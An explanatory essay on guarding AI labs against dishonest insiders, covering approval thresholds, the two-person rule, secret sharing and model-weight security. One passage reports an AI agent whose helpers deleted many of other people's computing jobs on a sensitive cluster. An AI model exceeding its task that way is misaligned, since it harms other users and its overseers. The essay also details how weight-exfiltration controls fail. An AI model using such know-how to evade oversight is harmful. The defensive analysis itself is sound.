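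The code also normally requires independent outside evaluators. A developer can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified after a proper search. The developer first decides whether either exception applies, although the AI Office can question that decision.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can therefore reverse a release, though usually after people have begun to use the model.

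Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law gives state officials information that a compromised executive might prefer to hide, but it doesn't give them a vote on the release.

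### Evaluators inside the lab

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every leading lab host evaluators from outside organisations such as METR, with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, examine how it trains its models and test the finished models. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors and has since begun working with such evaluators.

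Embedded evaluators without a vote don't increase the number of people needed to approve a release. They mainly help by providing a separate source of evidence, so the author of the lab's report can no longer deceive everyone. In the earlier example, one reviewer with separate tests reduced the chance of missing a danger from 20% to 4%, but only because that reviewer could refuse to approve the release. An evaluator without this power has to convince someone who has it before the release.

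Anthropic's existing arrangements don't guarantee that outside reviewers will comment before the executives act. The company sends the reviewers a Risk Report within a week of sending it to the board and trustees, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to complete the outside review before the board and trustees consider the report, and may make this compulsory later.

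Since April 2026, Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, and the trust has been able to request a review itself. Reviewing organisations can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their reviewers can't have close personal relationships with its staff. These rules make the reviewers more independent, but the company still proposes which reviewers to use.

Evaluators who work inside a lab for years may also start to sympathise with it. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but a dispute at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised this concern about them. In 2012, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her, and a court threw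 out her lawsuit. Moving evaluators between labs every few years would make them less likely to develop such sympathies, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the lab works.

### A government veto

Amodei's November essay proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that he suggested letting the government block training or releases. Labs would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. With this wait, evaluators who can only report a danger would have more time to persuade someone who can act on it.

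The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published earlier that year, which differ on who could block a release. Under OpenAI's plan, an evaluator could not block one. Anthropic's plan resembled the way the US approves aircraft and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

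A government veto would add a check that a lab's leaders couldn't overrule. To force a wrongful approval, an adversary would have to compromise the agency as well as the lab, though this might require compromising only one more person if a single official made the agency's decision. If the agency relied on the lab's own report, a false report could deceive both the agency and the lab's leaders. The veto would therefore be much more useful with independent evaluators.

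It would also create a new way to block good models. An official could hold up a release out of excessive caution, to help a competitor or to punish a company for its politics. A right of appeal to a court would help, and so would requiring the official to give written reasons by a fixed date. If the date passed without a decision, a dangerous model should stay unreleased, as it should when a board is deadlocked.

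VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Here the phrase means that established companies get the government to adopt rules that protect them from competition. This is a real danger, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can easily pay for permanent evaluators and long waits, while a start-up might not survive them. The largest labs could also recommend tests that they already know how to pass.

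But the plan would restrict its supporters too. The waiting period would most slow the companies whose models can already help build their successors. A law could also exempt small developers until their models reached a dangerous level of capability. In its policy, Anthropic recommends sparing small developers unnecessary burdens. Someone outside the industry would have to set that capability level, because large labs could otherwise choose one that suited them.

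Sacks himself thinks developers are responsible for making their technology safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. This avoids the risk of a captured agency but leaves every approval to people employed by the lab or chosen by its shareholders and trustees. Lawsuits would still give developers a reason to be careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers legal liability vital but insufficient, and Amodei also wants to keep it alongside regulation. Courts can make a company pay for harm after a release, but that helps little if the harm is too large for any company to repay.

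The risk of capture is a good reason to separate the powers that new rules would create. An adversary would have to influence several organisations if the lab paid into a common fund, an independent body chose the evaluators, and a government agency decided on the release. If the lab instead selected and paid its own evaluators, it could influence the agency's evidence without corrupting any official.

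## Does requiring two people stop a dishonest insider?

Most of the sensitive actions at an AI lab never reach a board or a release committee. An engineer who wants to change a running system usually needs only one colleague's approval. This two-person rule is a 2-of-2 threshold, so a dishonest insider can't act alone. But the insider has to win over or deceive only one colleague, and can often choose which one.

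### Two crews for every launch

The US military applies the rule most strictly to nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with one, and each member of the pair has to understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

Two officers share each launch control centre for the Minuteman, a long-range missile that the Air Force keeps in underground silos. *Launching Missiles*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, describes how they check that the order is genuine, take two keys from a safe and turn them at the same moment. At Delta One, a Cold War launch centre that the National Park Service now preserves, the two switches are 12 feet apart, so one officer couldn't turn both at once.

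When a missile crew turns its keys, it sends only one "launch vote". A launch takes two votes from separate crews, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. A rogue crew therefore can't launch a missile alone, and an adversary would need to compromise at least four officers. One crew can't block an authorised launch either, because several other launch centres can override it. The system tolerates one compromised crew whether it tries to launch or to block a launch, which a simple 2-of-2 rule can't do.

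The Air Force also assigns the officers to shifts, so they don't choose each other. The crews sit in separate bunkers, and officers undergo screening to identify anyone who has become unreliable. But every crew acts on the same launch order, which the president can give alone. The crews check that the order is genuine without judging whether it is wise.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted the two-person rule in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator, gave journalists large numbers of secret files. The agency began to require two administrators to work together in systems that held highly classified material.

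A 2014 NSA memo to Congress said that a colleague had typed a password at Snowden's terminal at his request, and that Snowden had captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If the memo is right, the colleague was trusting rather than corrupt, and might also have approved a request from Snowden under the new rule.

### Choosing an accomplice

Suppose 1% of an engineer's colleagues would help to steal or sabotage something. If the lab assigns a partner at random, a dishonest engineer gets an accomplice once in 100 times. If the engineer can choose among 50 colleagues, the chance that at least one of them would help is

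1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

The written rule is the same in both cases, but letting the engineer choose makes it almost 40 times as likely to fail.

This calculation assumes that the engineer can approach honest colleagues without any risk. In reality, one of them may report the approach. Let r be the chance that an honest colleague does so, and suppose the engineer asks people one at a time until somebody agrees or reports. Each approach has a 1% chance of finding an accomplice, and a chance of q = 0.99 × (1 − r) of ending with a refusal and no report. The chance of finding an accomplice among 50 colleagues before anyone reports is then

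0.01 × (1 − q⁵⁰) / (1 − q).

| Chance that an honest colleague reports an approach | Engineer finds an accomplice | Somebody reports the engineer first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

Even if only one in ten honest colleagues would report being approached, the engineer's chance of success falls by three-quarters. If all of them would, the engineer gets only one attempt, and choosing a partner is no better than accepting a random one.

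There is some evidence that the possibility of being reported deters people. In an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026, *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*) found substantially less bribery when a monitor was present. They attribute the drop to people's belief that the monitor would expose them. A lab therefore needs a reporting system that a would-be briber expects colleagues to use.

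The table is too optimistic because insiders don't approach people at random. They can start with a friend who has complained about the company, or with someone who has already bent a smaller rule for them. If that person has a 20% chance of agreeing, the engineer's first attempt is 20 times as likely to succeed as an approach to a random colleague. The engineer may also not need to reveal the plan, because a reviewer who trusts them can honestly approve a harmful change that looks routine.

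### Can accomplices trust each other?

Someone willing to cheat an employer may also be willing to cheat an accomplice. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma*, tested whether this stops people from colluding. They put 378 students in Rome into groups of six for 30 rounds. In each round, a student could take a safe payment of 2 units or pair up for a dice game. One player rolled in private and reported a number, then the other did the same. If the numbers matched, each player earned that amount. But if the second player reported exactly one less than the first, the second player took everything.

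Honest players would have earned only about 1.07 units on average, so entering the game made sense mainly for people who planned to lie and expected their partner to lie too. Even so, 82% to 84% of students entered when they knew only what their current partner had reported in the previous round, and 94% entered when they could see what everyone in their group had reported. Betrayal was also rarest when everyone's reports were public. People collude more easily when they can see who else is willing to break the rules, so an insider can more easily find a second approver in a workplace where everyone knows who approves changes without reading them.

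Players in the game could not report each other, which removed the main danger of approaching a stranger. Andrighetto and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people could change partners. Dishonest players looked for other liars, and honest players often stayed with a partner whose lies earned them money. So someone who would never take part in a fraud may still say nothing about it.

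Collusion is common in the frauds that companies discover. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a 2020 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which 51.4% of cases involved more than one person, and an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG in which 62% of 750 fraudsters had colluded. The colluders in KPMG's analysis tended to be more senior and longer-serving than those who acted alone. These figures show that people do find accomplices, but not how often requiring a second signature deterred fraud.

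### Bribing two officials

Economists call the two-person rule the "four-eyes principle". *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it on 192 participants at the University of Munich. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted the money then decided whether to do the briber a favour. The favour was worth 16 units to the briber, cost the official 4, and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

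In some groups, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice won, so either official could veto the deal.

Bribers got their favour in 25% of cases when one official decided. If two such officials had decided independently, both would have granted it in only about 6% of cases. Instead, pairs granted it in 47% of cases when each official received the full bribe, and in 42% when they had to split it.

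Schikora attributes this to pairs being better at seeing that a lasting arrangement was more profitable. An official who kept a bribe and did nothing in return gained in that round but risked smaller bribes later. In the pairs' messages, arguments about profit also displaced concern for the people who would lose.

Schikora's pairs were more likely than the lone officials to do what the briber paid for. The lone officials were not necessarily more honest, because a deal also counted as a failure if the official kept the bribe and did nothing. But an engineer who takes a thief's money and then leaves the system alone does the lab little harm.

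### What happens when the two can talk

Whether a second approver makes corruption more likely, as in Schikora's result, seems to depend a lot on whether the two approvers can coordinate. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, compared pairs of officials who could chat for 30 seconds with pairs who couldn't. Both officials had to accept a bribe for it to succeed.

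| | Could not talk | Could talk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual officials who accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Bribes that both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Bribes that both refused | 25% | 38% |

Without conversation, each official accepted the bribe 50% of the time and both accepted 25% of the time, as expected if they decided independently. Talking barely changed how often individuals accepted, but it made the two officials much more likely to make the same choice, which helps a briber who needs both approvals.

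Horten's experiment was a student project with 177 participants, who received snacks instead of money. The harm to society was tearing up a sheet of blank paper, so the officials had little reason to feel guilty. The experiment is weak evidence by itself, but its result fits the studies Horten reviews. In China and Germany, Frank and colleagues let groups of three discuss their decisions and found no reduction in corruption. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch required two bribers, who couldn't communicate, to agree on paying an official. This reduced bribes when the game was repeated but had no effect when people played once.

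A lab can't stop two engineers from talking, and wouldn't want to, because discussion helps them find mistakes. But the reviewer can record a first judgement before they talk, as overseers can before a vote.

### Why pairs can behave worse than individuals

Dice games let researchers study joint dishonesty without anyone offering a bribe. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had one person roll a die in private and report the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported too. The pair earned money only if the numbers matched, and higher numbers paid more. Pairs reported matches nearly five times as often as expected from honest reporting, and about 50% more often than people who made both rolls alone.

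*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 versions of such experiments, with 10,923 participants. Groups averaged about 36% on a scale where 0% means honest reports and 100% means the most profitable lie every time.

Partners also behaved alike. In repeated dice games with equal pay, some people who rolled first reported a six every time. Of their partners, 68% matched every report, compared with 26% of everyone else's partners. Lying increased as the games went on. A reviewer who has approved one small evasion may find the next one easier to approve.

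One reason is that people can tell themselves they are lying for their partner's benefit. Shared wrongdoing can also bring people closer. In experiments described by Boston College, Nikolova and colleagues found that people expect being "partners-in-crime" to create a bond, and that they act on this belief.

Reviewers can also gain goodwill by checking less often. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) gave participants a task on which they could cheat for money, and assigned each one a leader who could check the results. Participants thought leaders who checked less often were more moral, competent and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in a later game. The benefit disappeared when the cheating was at the leader's own expense. A code reviewer who asks few questions may likewise be popular with colleagues, especially if the security team has to deal with the consequences of any mistake.

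The danger is probably smaller in an AI lab than in these experiments. Leib and colleagues included only settings in which nobody could detect or punish a lie. Groups scored about 47% in laboratories but 13% in field settings, and they lied less when their lies would hurt somebody else. The players also shared the profit, whereas a code reviewer normally gains nothing from a colleague's sabotage. The results are more relevant when both people would earn a bonus for meeting a launch date.

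### Does a second check catch honest mistakes?

A second person is also supposed to notice errors. Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check high-risk medicines. In a 1992 trial in Australia, Kruse and colleagues counted 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies of double-checking but considered only three good. One of those three found significantly fewer errors.

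Part of the problem is that the second nurse often doesn't make a separate check. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses, of which 3,563 required a double check. Only 36 of those 3,563 doses (1%) were checked independently. In more than 90% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the result of a calculation. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors, and each took more than six minutes.

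In the study, nurses made fewer errors when they chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it. They may have paid closer attention because they had a reason for concern, but other differences between those doses and the rest could also explain the result.

How much a second checker helps also depends on the kind of mistake. In a 2018 simulation, Douglass and colleagues planted two errors for emergency nurses to find. One was a wrong vial, which anyone could see by looking at the label, and 54% of single nurses and 100% of pairs caught it. The other was a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, which only 9% of single nurses and 33% of pairs caught.

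Software review has the same difficulty. A reviewer can easily spot a password in a file, but may have to reconstruct the author's reasoning to find a subtle flaw in a safety filter. If the author first explains why the change is safe, the reviewer may just follow the explanation.

### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that this could make the facilities less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) summarises Sagan's argument that extra guards can fail through a shared weakness, leave the work to each other, or make everyone overconfident.

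Every added guard could be a dishonest insider. If each guard has a 1% chance of being corrupt and can open the vault alone, the chance that at least one corrupt guard has access is 9.6% with ten guards and 18.2% with 20. If the vault instead opens only for two guards together, and someone else picks them at random, the chance that both are corrupt is about 0.01%. Requiring another approval therefore reduces the risk, even though increasing the number of people who may approve something raises it.

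Shirking can cancel the benefit of that extra approval. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of dangerous changes. With two reviewers, each relaxes because the other will also look, and catches only 50%. Together they catch

1 − 0.5² = 75%,

which is worse than one careful person. To do better than that person, each of the two must catch at least 56%.

A second reviewer can make engineers overconfident and lead them to submit more dangerous changes. Two careful, independent reviewers would miss 4% of dangerous changes, compared with 20% for one. If engineers submitted more than five times as many dangerous changes as before, more would get through despite the second reviewer. An increase that large is unlikely, but a smaller one would still reduce the benefit.

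Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's argument in a computer simulation that added guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of the three mechanisms. With shared weaknesses, adding guards could make the system less secure, and shirking made that problem worse. Overconfidence alone didn't cause a failure. A simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but not how much real guards shirk.

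The design researcher Don Norman supports Sagan in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), arguing that many attempts to improve security weaken it. An approval system can weaken security by being too slow. If an engineer has to wait two days for a second approval, a helpful colleague may lend a password, which lets one person act as two people.

### Making the second person count

A lab can prevent an insider from choosing who reviews a request by having software assign a qualified reviewer at random. But an insider with one accomplice among 50 reviewers could keep withdrawing and resubmitting the request until the software picked the accomplice. The chance of this happening within 50 attempts is about 64%. The software should therefore assign a resubmitted request to the same reviewer.

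A randomly assigned reviewer may not know the system. If only three people understand a piece of code, the lab can ask one of them to judge whether it works and a randomly assigned engineer to check that it matches the request. Both should have to approve.

The reviewer also needs separate evidence. In a software review, that means reading the actual change and running a test the author didn't write. For a request to copy files, it means checking with the project's owner that the work requires the files. As with a board resolution, the approval should cover only the version the reviewer saw.

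The reviewer should also come from another team, with a different manager and less to gain from the launch. The reviewer's manager should treat careful refusals as part of the job, since colleagues may reward approvals instead.

Finally, anyone who receives a suspicious request needs a safe way to report it to someone outside both their own management chain and the requester's. Leib suggests forgiving people for their part in wrongdoing when they come forward. This gives an accomplice a way to back out and makes every approach riskier for the insider, because even a colleague who agrees to help may report it later.

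A lab can measure whether its staff would use this system, much as companies test employees with fake phishing emails. With the staff's general consent, a security team could have a trusted employee ask colleagues to approve something clearly improper. If 60% of them reported it, a real insider would have about a 1.7% chance of finding an accomplice by the formula above, assuming 1% of colleagues are corruptible. The true figure would be higher if people guessed the request was a test, or if they would hesitate to report a friend.

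## Can custody of model weights be divided so that no one person can take them?

Software usually enforces a two-person rule, so an administrator who controls the software can switch the rule off. For model weights in storage, a lab can instead encrypt the files and divide the key among several people. No administrator can then change a setting to let one of them open the files alone.

### Hiding a number on a line

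In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method of secret sharing that divides a secret into n shares, so that any k of them can restore it but fewer than k reveal nothing about it. When k is 2, the method uses a straight line, because it takes two points to determine a line.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. A computer picks a random slope between 0 and 10, in this case 5, and calculates three points on the line 7 + 5x:

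- At x = 1, the line gives 12, which leaves 1.
- At x = 2, it gives 17, which leaves 6.
- At x = 3, it gives 22, which leaves 0.

The three people receive the shares 1, 6 and 0, and the computer erases the line.

The first two people can combine their shares to find that the line rises by 6 − 1 = 5 at each step. Going back one step from the first share gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The first and third people can do the same. Their shares differ by −1, or 10 modulo 11, over two steps, so the line again rises by 5 at each step.

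The first person alone knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 1. Every possible secret fits that fact, each with a different slope.

| Possible secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that fits | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The computer was equally likely to pick any of these slopes, so someone with only one share has no reason to prefer one secret to another. More computing power wouldn't help. For higher thresholds the method uses curves instead of lines, and real systems replace 11 with a prime number dozens of digits long.

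The tolerances are the same as for votes. Up to k − 1 dishonest holders learn nothing about the key, and the remaining holders can still recover it if up to n − k shares are lost. The cryptologists whose election key was lost had no margin for lost shares.

A holder can also lie. If the second person hands in 9 instead of 6, combining it with the first share gives a secret of 4, and nothing in the two shares shows that this is wrong. Adding the third share shows that someone lied, because the three points aren't on one line, but it doesn't show who, because any two points fit a line. With a fourth holder, the three honest points would line up and expose the false one. Later versions of the method publish check values so anyone can test a share before using it.

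Whoever creates the key could also keep a copy. To prevent this, each of the three people can choose a secret line and send each of the others a different point on it. Everyone adds up the points they receive. The key is the sum of the three secrets, and nobody has ever seen it.

### Using a key that nobody holds

Recovering the key puts it on one machine, where a thief could copy it. In 1989, Yvo Desmedt and Yair Frankel described threshold cryptography, which avoids this by letting the holders use the key together without assembling it.

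The first two holders can calculate the secret as twice the first share minus the second (2 × 1 − 6 = −4, or 7). Many encryption systems use a key as an exponent, and exponents allow the same calculation without revealing the shares. Suppose the holders need to raise 2 to the power of the secret, modulo 23. The first holder sends 2¹ = 2 and the second sends 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18. Anyone can then square the first number and divide by the second:

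2² / 18 = 13 (modulo 23).

This is correct, because 2⁷ = 128, which also leaves 13. An onlooker could work out the shares from the messages when the numbers are this small, but no known method on an ordinary computer could do so in a useful time if the numbers were hundreds of digits long.

A lab could use this for decryption by encrypting the weights with an ordinary key, encrypting that key with the shared one, and having the holders decrypt it together when a machine needs the weights. The holders can also sign software together. If the lab's machines run only software signed this way, no single engineer can install a program that copies the weights. But the signers still need a reliable way to see what they are signing, which Bybit's signers didn't have.

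### A running model has to be unlocked

Even with threshold decryption, the machine that requests the weights ends up with a usable copy, because its processors need the weights in memory to run the model. A large lab serves its models from thousands of machines that restart at all hours, so it can't have three people approve every restart. In practice, the machines get the key automatically. Whoever controls them may then be able to read the weights without any key holder's approval.

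Labs have four main defences against this, and each leaves some people able to get round it.

Multi-party authorisation restricts who can log in to the machines. In 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* called for it on every system that labs use to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Engineers would get only temporary access, with a colleague's approval, as in the company's later plans for model weights. Anthropic argued that even new labs without large resources could do this. The control has the weaknesses of any pair of approvers, and it can also be bypassed through emergency accounts that skip the second approval or by administrators who can change the list of approvers.

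A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it internally, so the key never leaves. An attacker who breaks into the surrounding computer can use the module to decrypt something but can't copy the key. However, the module can't run a model with terabytes of weights. It will also carry out operations for anyone who presents the right credentials, and its owner has to trust the manufacturer.

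Confidential computing extends some of this protection to the weights while they are in use. The processor encrypts the data in its memory and receives the key to the weights only after proving to a remote computer which software it is running. An administrator can then no longer simply read the memory. But the people who approve the software can still approve a program that leaks the weights, and a supplier's employee who can sign false proofs could defeat the check. Someone with physical access to the server might also extract its secret keys, as the TEE.fail attack did in October 2025 by spying on the memory connections of protected servers with equipment costing less than $1,000.

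Limits on outgoing data are meant to stop someone who has reached the weights from getting the files out. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and a group of machines is allowed to send out 4 gigabytes of text an hour. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 500 hours, or about three weeks, and users would notice that the model had stopped answering. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of the traffic would need almost six years.

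Compressing the weights would shorten these times. A lab that sends out 100 times as much text also has to set limits for separate groups of machines, since 2 terabytes would fit into five hours of its total output. Limits on output don't stop a technician from carrying out a disk, and they don't protect against a network engineer who can raise them alone.

People can also misuse a model without taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of the most capable. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of the breach in April 2026, but by then the contractors had been able to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They took no weights, so they did not need anyone's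 approval for weight access.

### RAND's nine routes and five levels

RAND (2024) focused on weights because stealing them saves an attacker nearly all the cost of a model. It cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Weights are also easier to protect than a model's design, which many engineers need to know and could leak from memory.

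The study's 38 attack methods fall into nine categories. Attackers can run unauthorised code, use stolen credentials, undermine the access controls or bypass them. They can exploit weaknesses specific to AI, get into data or networks in less obvious ways, enter a building, tamper with supplies, or recruit and pressure people. Dividing a key helps against a corrupt or careless key holder, but most of these methods target the machines.

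RAND then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
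| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

To limit the danger from insiders, RAND advised labs to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, and set up a programme to detect insider threats. It also recommended interfaces that let researchers use a model without being able to copy it. Most research doesn't need the complete files, so these interfaces can greatly reduce the number of people able to steal the weights without slowing much work down.

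The levels are expert judgements, not measurements. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. The interviewees sometimes disagreed sharply. But the researchers looked for a real case of each attack method, and nearly always found one or a close parallel.

### Where labs stand in 2026

Two years later, frontier labs are at roughly level 3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 assessment. It argues that this is too low for models with the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, and that labs should start by bringing their riskiest internal models up to level 4. These include versions without safeguards, which researchers use for testing and which would be especially useful to a thief.

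Anthropic has published the most detail about its controls. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten, including approval by a second employee for access to weights, limits on outgoing data, hardware security keys, a ban on unapproved software, and a fresh login every hour for privileged accounts. Some of these go beyond level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts the software ban as a level 4 measure, but notes that Anthropic limits outgoing data through its network settings, whereas level 4 requires hardware to enforce the limit. A hardware limit, such as a cable with a fixed capacity, still holds if an attacker takes over the network's administration, because it can't be changed through settings.

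The list was the same in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. The redactions keep useful information from attackers, but outsiders can't tell whether the second approval has exceptions.

Monitoring has gaps too. The same commentary describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't monitoring that employee's use of AI and found out only because the agent's helpers deleted many of other people's computing jobs. Someone quietly copying files would not have been noticed that way.

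Anthropic aims to record all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and models. It also plans many security improvements and hopes to finish most of them by July 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres to these plans. But it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. If so, the models most worth stealing could exist months before the lab finishes strengthening its defences.

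Stronger isolation looks more practical than it did in the spring. In May, Anthropic doubted that it could use isolated networks within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes to find out how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a system that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. This would expose someone who secretly replaced a model, but not someone who copied it.

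Confidential computing has had less attention. In February, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company considered studying whether it could use the technique throughout a model's development. But the two ambitious security projects it had under way by April were the isolated prototype and the check on answers.

Other labs have published less. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports some evidence that OpenAI is taking steps similar to Anthropic's, but finds that the details of how OpenAI would secure "Critical" models during development are vague or missing. An outsider therefore can't tell how many people at OpenAI would have to be compromised for a model to be taken.

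### The insiders whom the promise leaves out

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3, its security standard for more dangerous models, is meant to stop. The term covers any insider who has permanent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, whether or not they have special skill. The two-person rule is supposed to restrain these people and still applies to them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its defences as a whole would stop them.

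This also complicates the comparison with RAND, because RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders. Anthropic may meet that level against criminal gangs but not against its own staff.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the exclusion. The standard was mainly a response to models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic expected the danger to come from many people using a model without safeguards, and thought a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so they hardly changed the overall risk.

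The first argument was reasonable in 2025 but gets weaker as the safeguards improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* acknowledges that closing the other routes to an unrestricted model makes stealing the weights more attractive. It also says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new hacking techniques.

The second argument depends on how many insiders there are, which has been publicly disputed. A critic pointed out that Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage but ran its models in data centres owned by Amazon and Google, which also develop AI. A senior executive at such a company might be able to order staff to copy the weights from its own machines. The critic thought this unlikely but not absurd, and concluded that Anthropic was not keeping its promise.

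An Anthropic employee replied that anyone with authorised access counts as an insider, including people at a cloud provider, so the policy already excluded them. The employee added that the main concern with models of that generation was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and executives at large technology companies added little to that risk. The critic answered that this reading increased the number of excluded people from perhaps 50–100 to 2,000–3,000, and that hardly anyone outside Anthropic would read the policy that way.

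If each insider independently had a one in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 0.7% with 75 insiders and 22% with 2,500. The employee offered to argue for clearer wording, but the definition Anthropic published in February 2026 still doesn't specify whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders.

Anthropic's industry-wide recommendation for models that could automate AI research covers even the chief executive and also calls for roughly level 4 security. It would let labs that had all joined a credible safety agreement stop treating one another as potential thieves, which would make the standard cheaper to meet. But a rival's signature doesn't restrain a dishonest engineer who works there.

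### The internet's root key

Since 2010 the internet's address system has relied on a key that no one person can use. When a computer looks up the address of a website, digital signatures can confirm that nobody has altered the answer. These signatures all trace back to one root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in hardware security modules at two sites, in California and Virginia.

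About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony at one of the sites. Each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the internet community who don't work for ICANN. Each officer has the key to a deposit box in the site's safe, and the box contains a smart card. Three of the seven cards switch on the module, which signs the working keys for the next few months. Other people can then use the working keys every day while the root key stays locked away.

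Seven more volunteers, originally from seven different countries, hold recovery cards. If ICANN lost all its modules, five of these cards could unlock an encrypted backup of the key.

| Task | Rule | Tolerance against misuse | Tolerance against absence or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the key at one site | 3 of 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Restore the key from a backup | 5 of 7 | 4 | 2 |

Ordinary ceremonies happen more often than recovery, so they have a lower threshold that lets them go ahead despite a few absences. Recovery is more dangerous because someone who restores the key outside a module could copy it. Only recovery uses secret sharing. In ordinary ceremonies, the module holds the whole key and counts the cards itself, so ICANN has to trust the manufacturer.

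The officers also need ICANN staff to let them into the building and open the safes, so three corrupt officers couldn't use the key by themselves. ICANN publishes the script of each ceremony in advance, streams the event, and keeps the video and logs online. Conspirators would have to deceive everyone watching or find a way to work off camera.

In February 2020, the lock on a safe in California failed, and the ceremony was delayed four days until a locksmith opened the safe. The system's thresholds, which allowed for missing people, didn't cover a broken lock. In April, the pandemic kept the officers from travelling. Some of them posted their deposit-box keys to ICANN in tamper-evident bags and watched by video while a small team of staff carried out the ceremony. The team produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so nobody would have to travel again that year.

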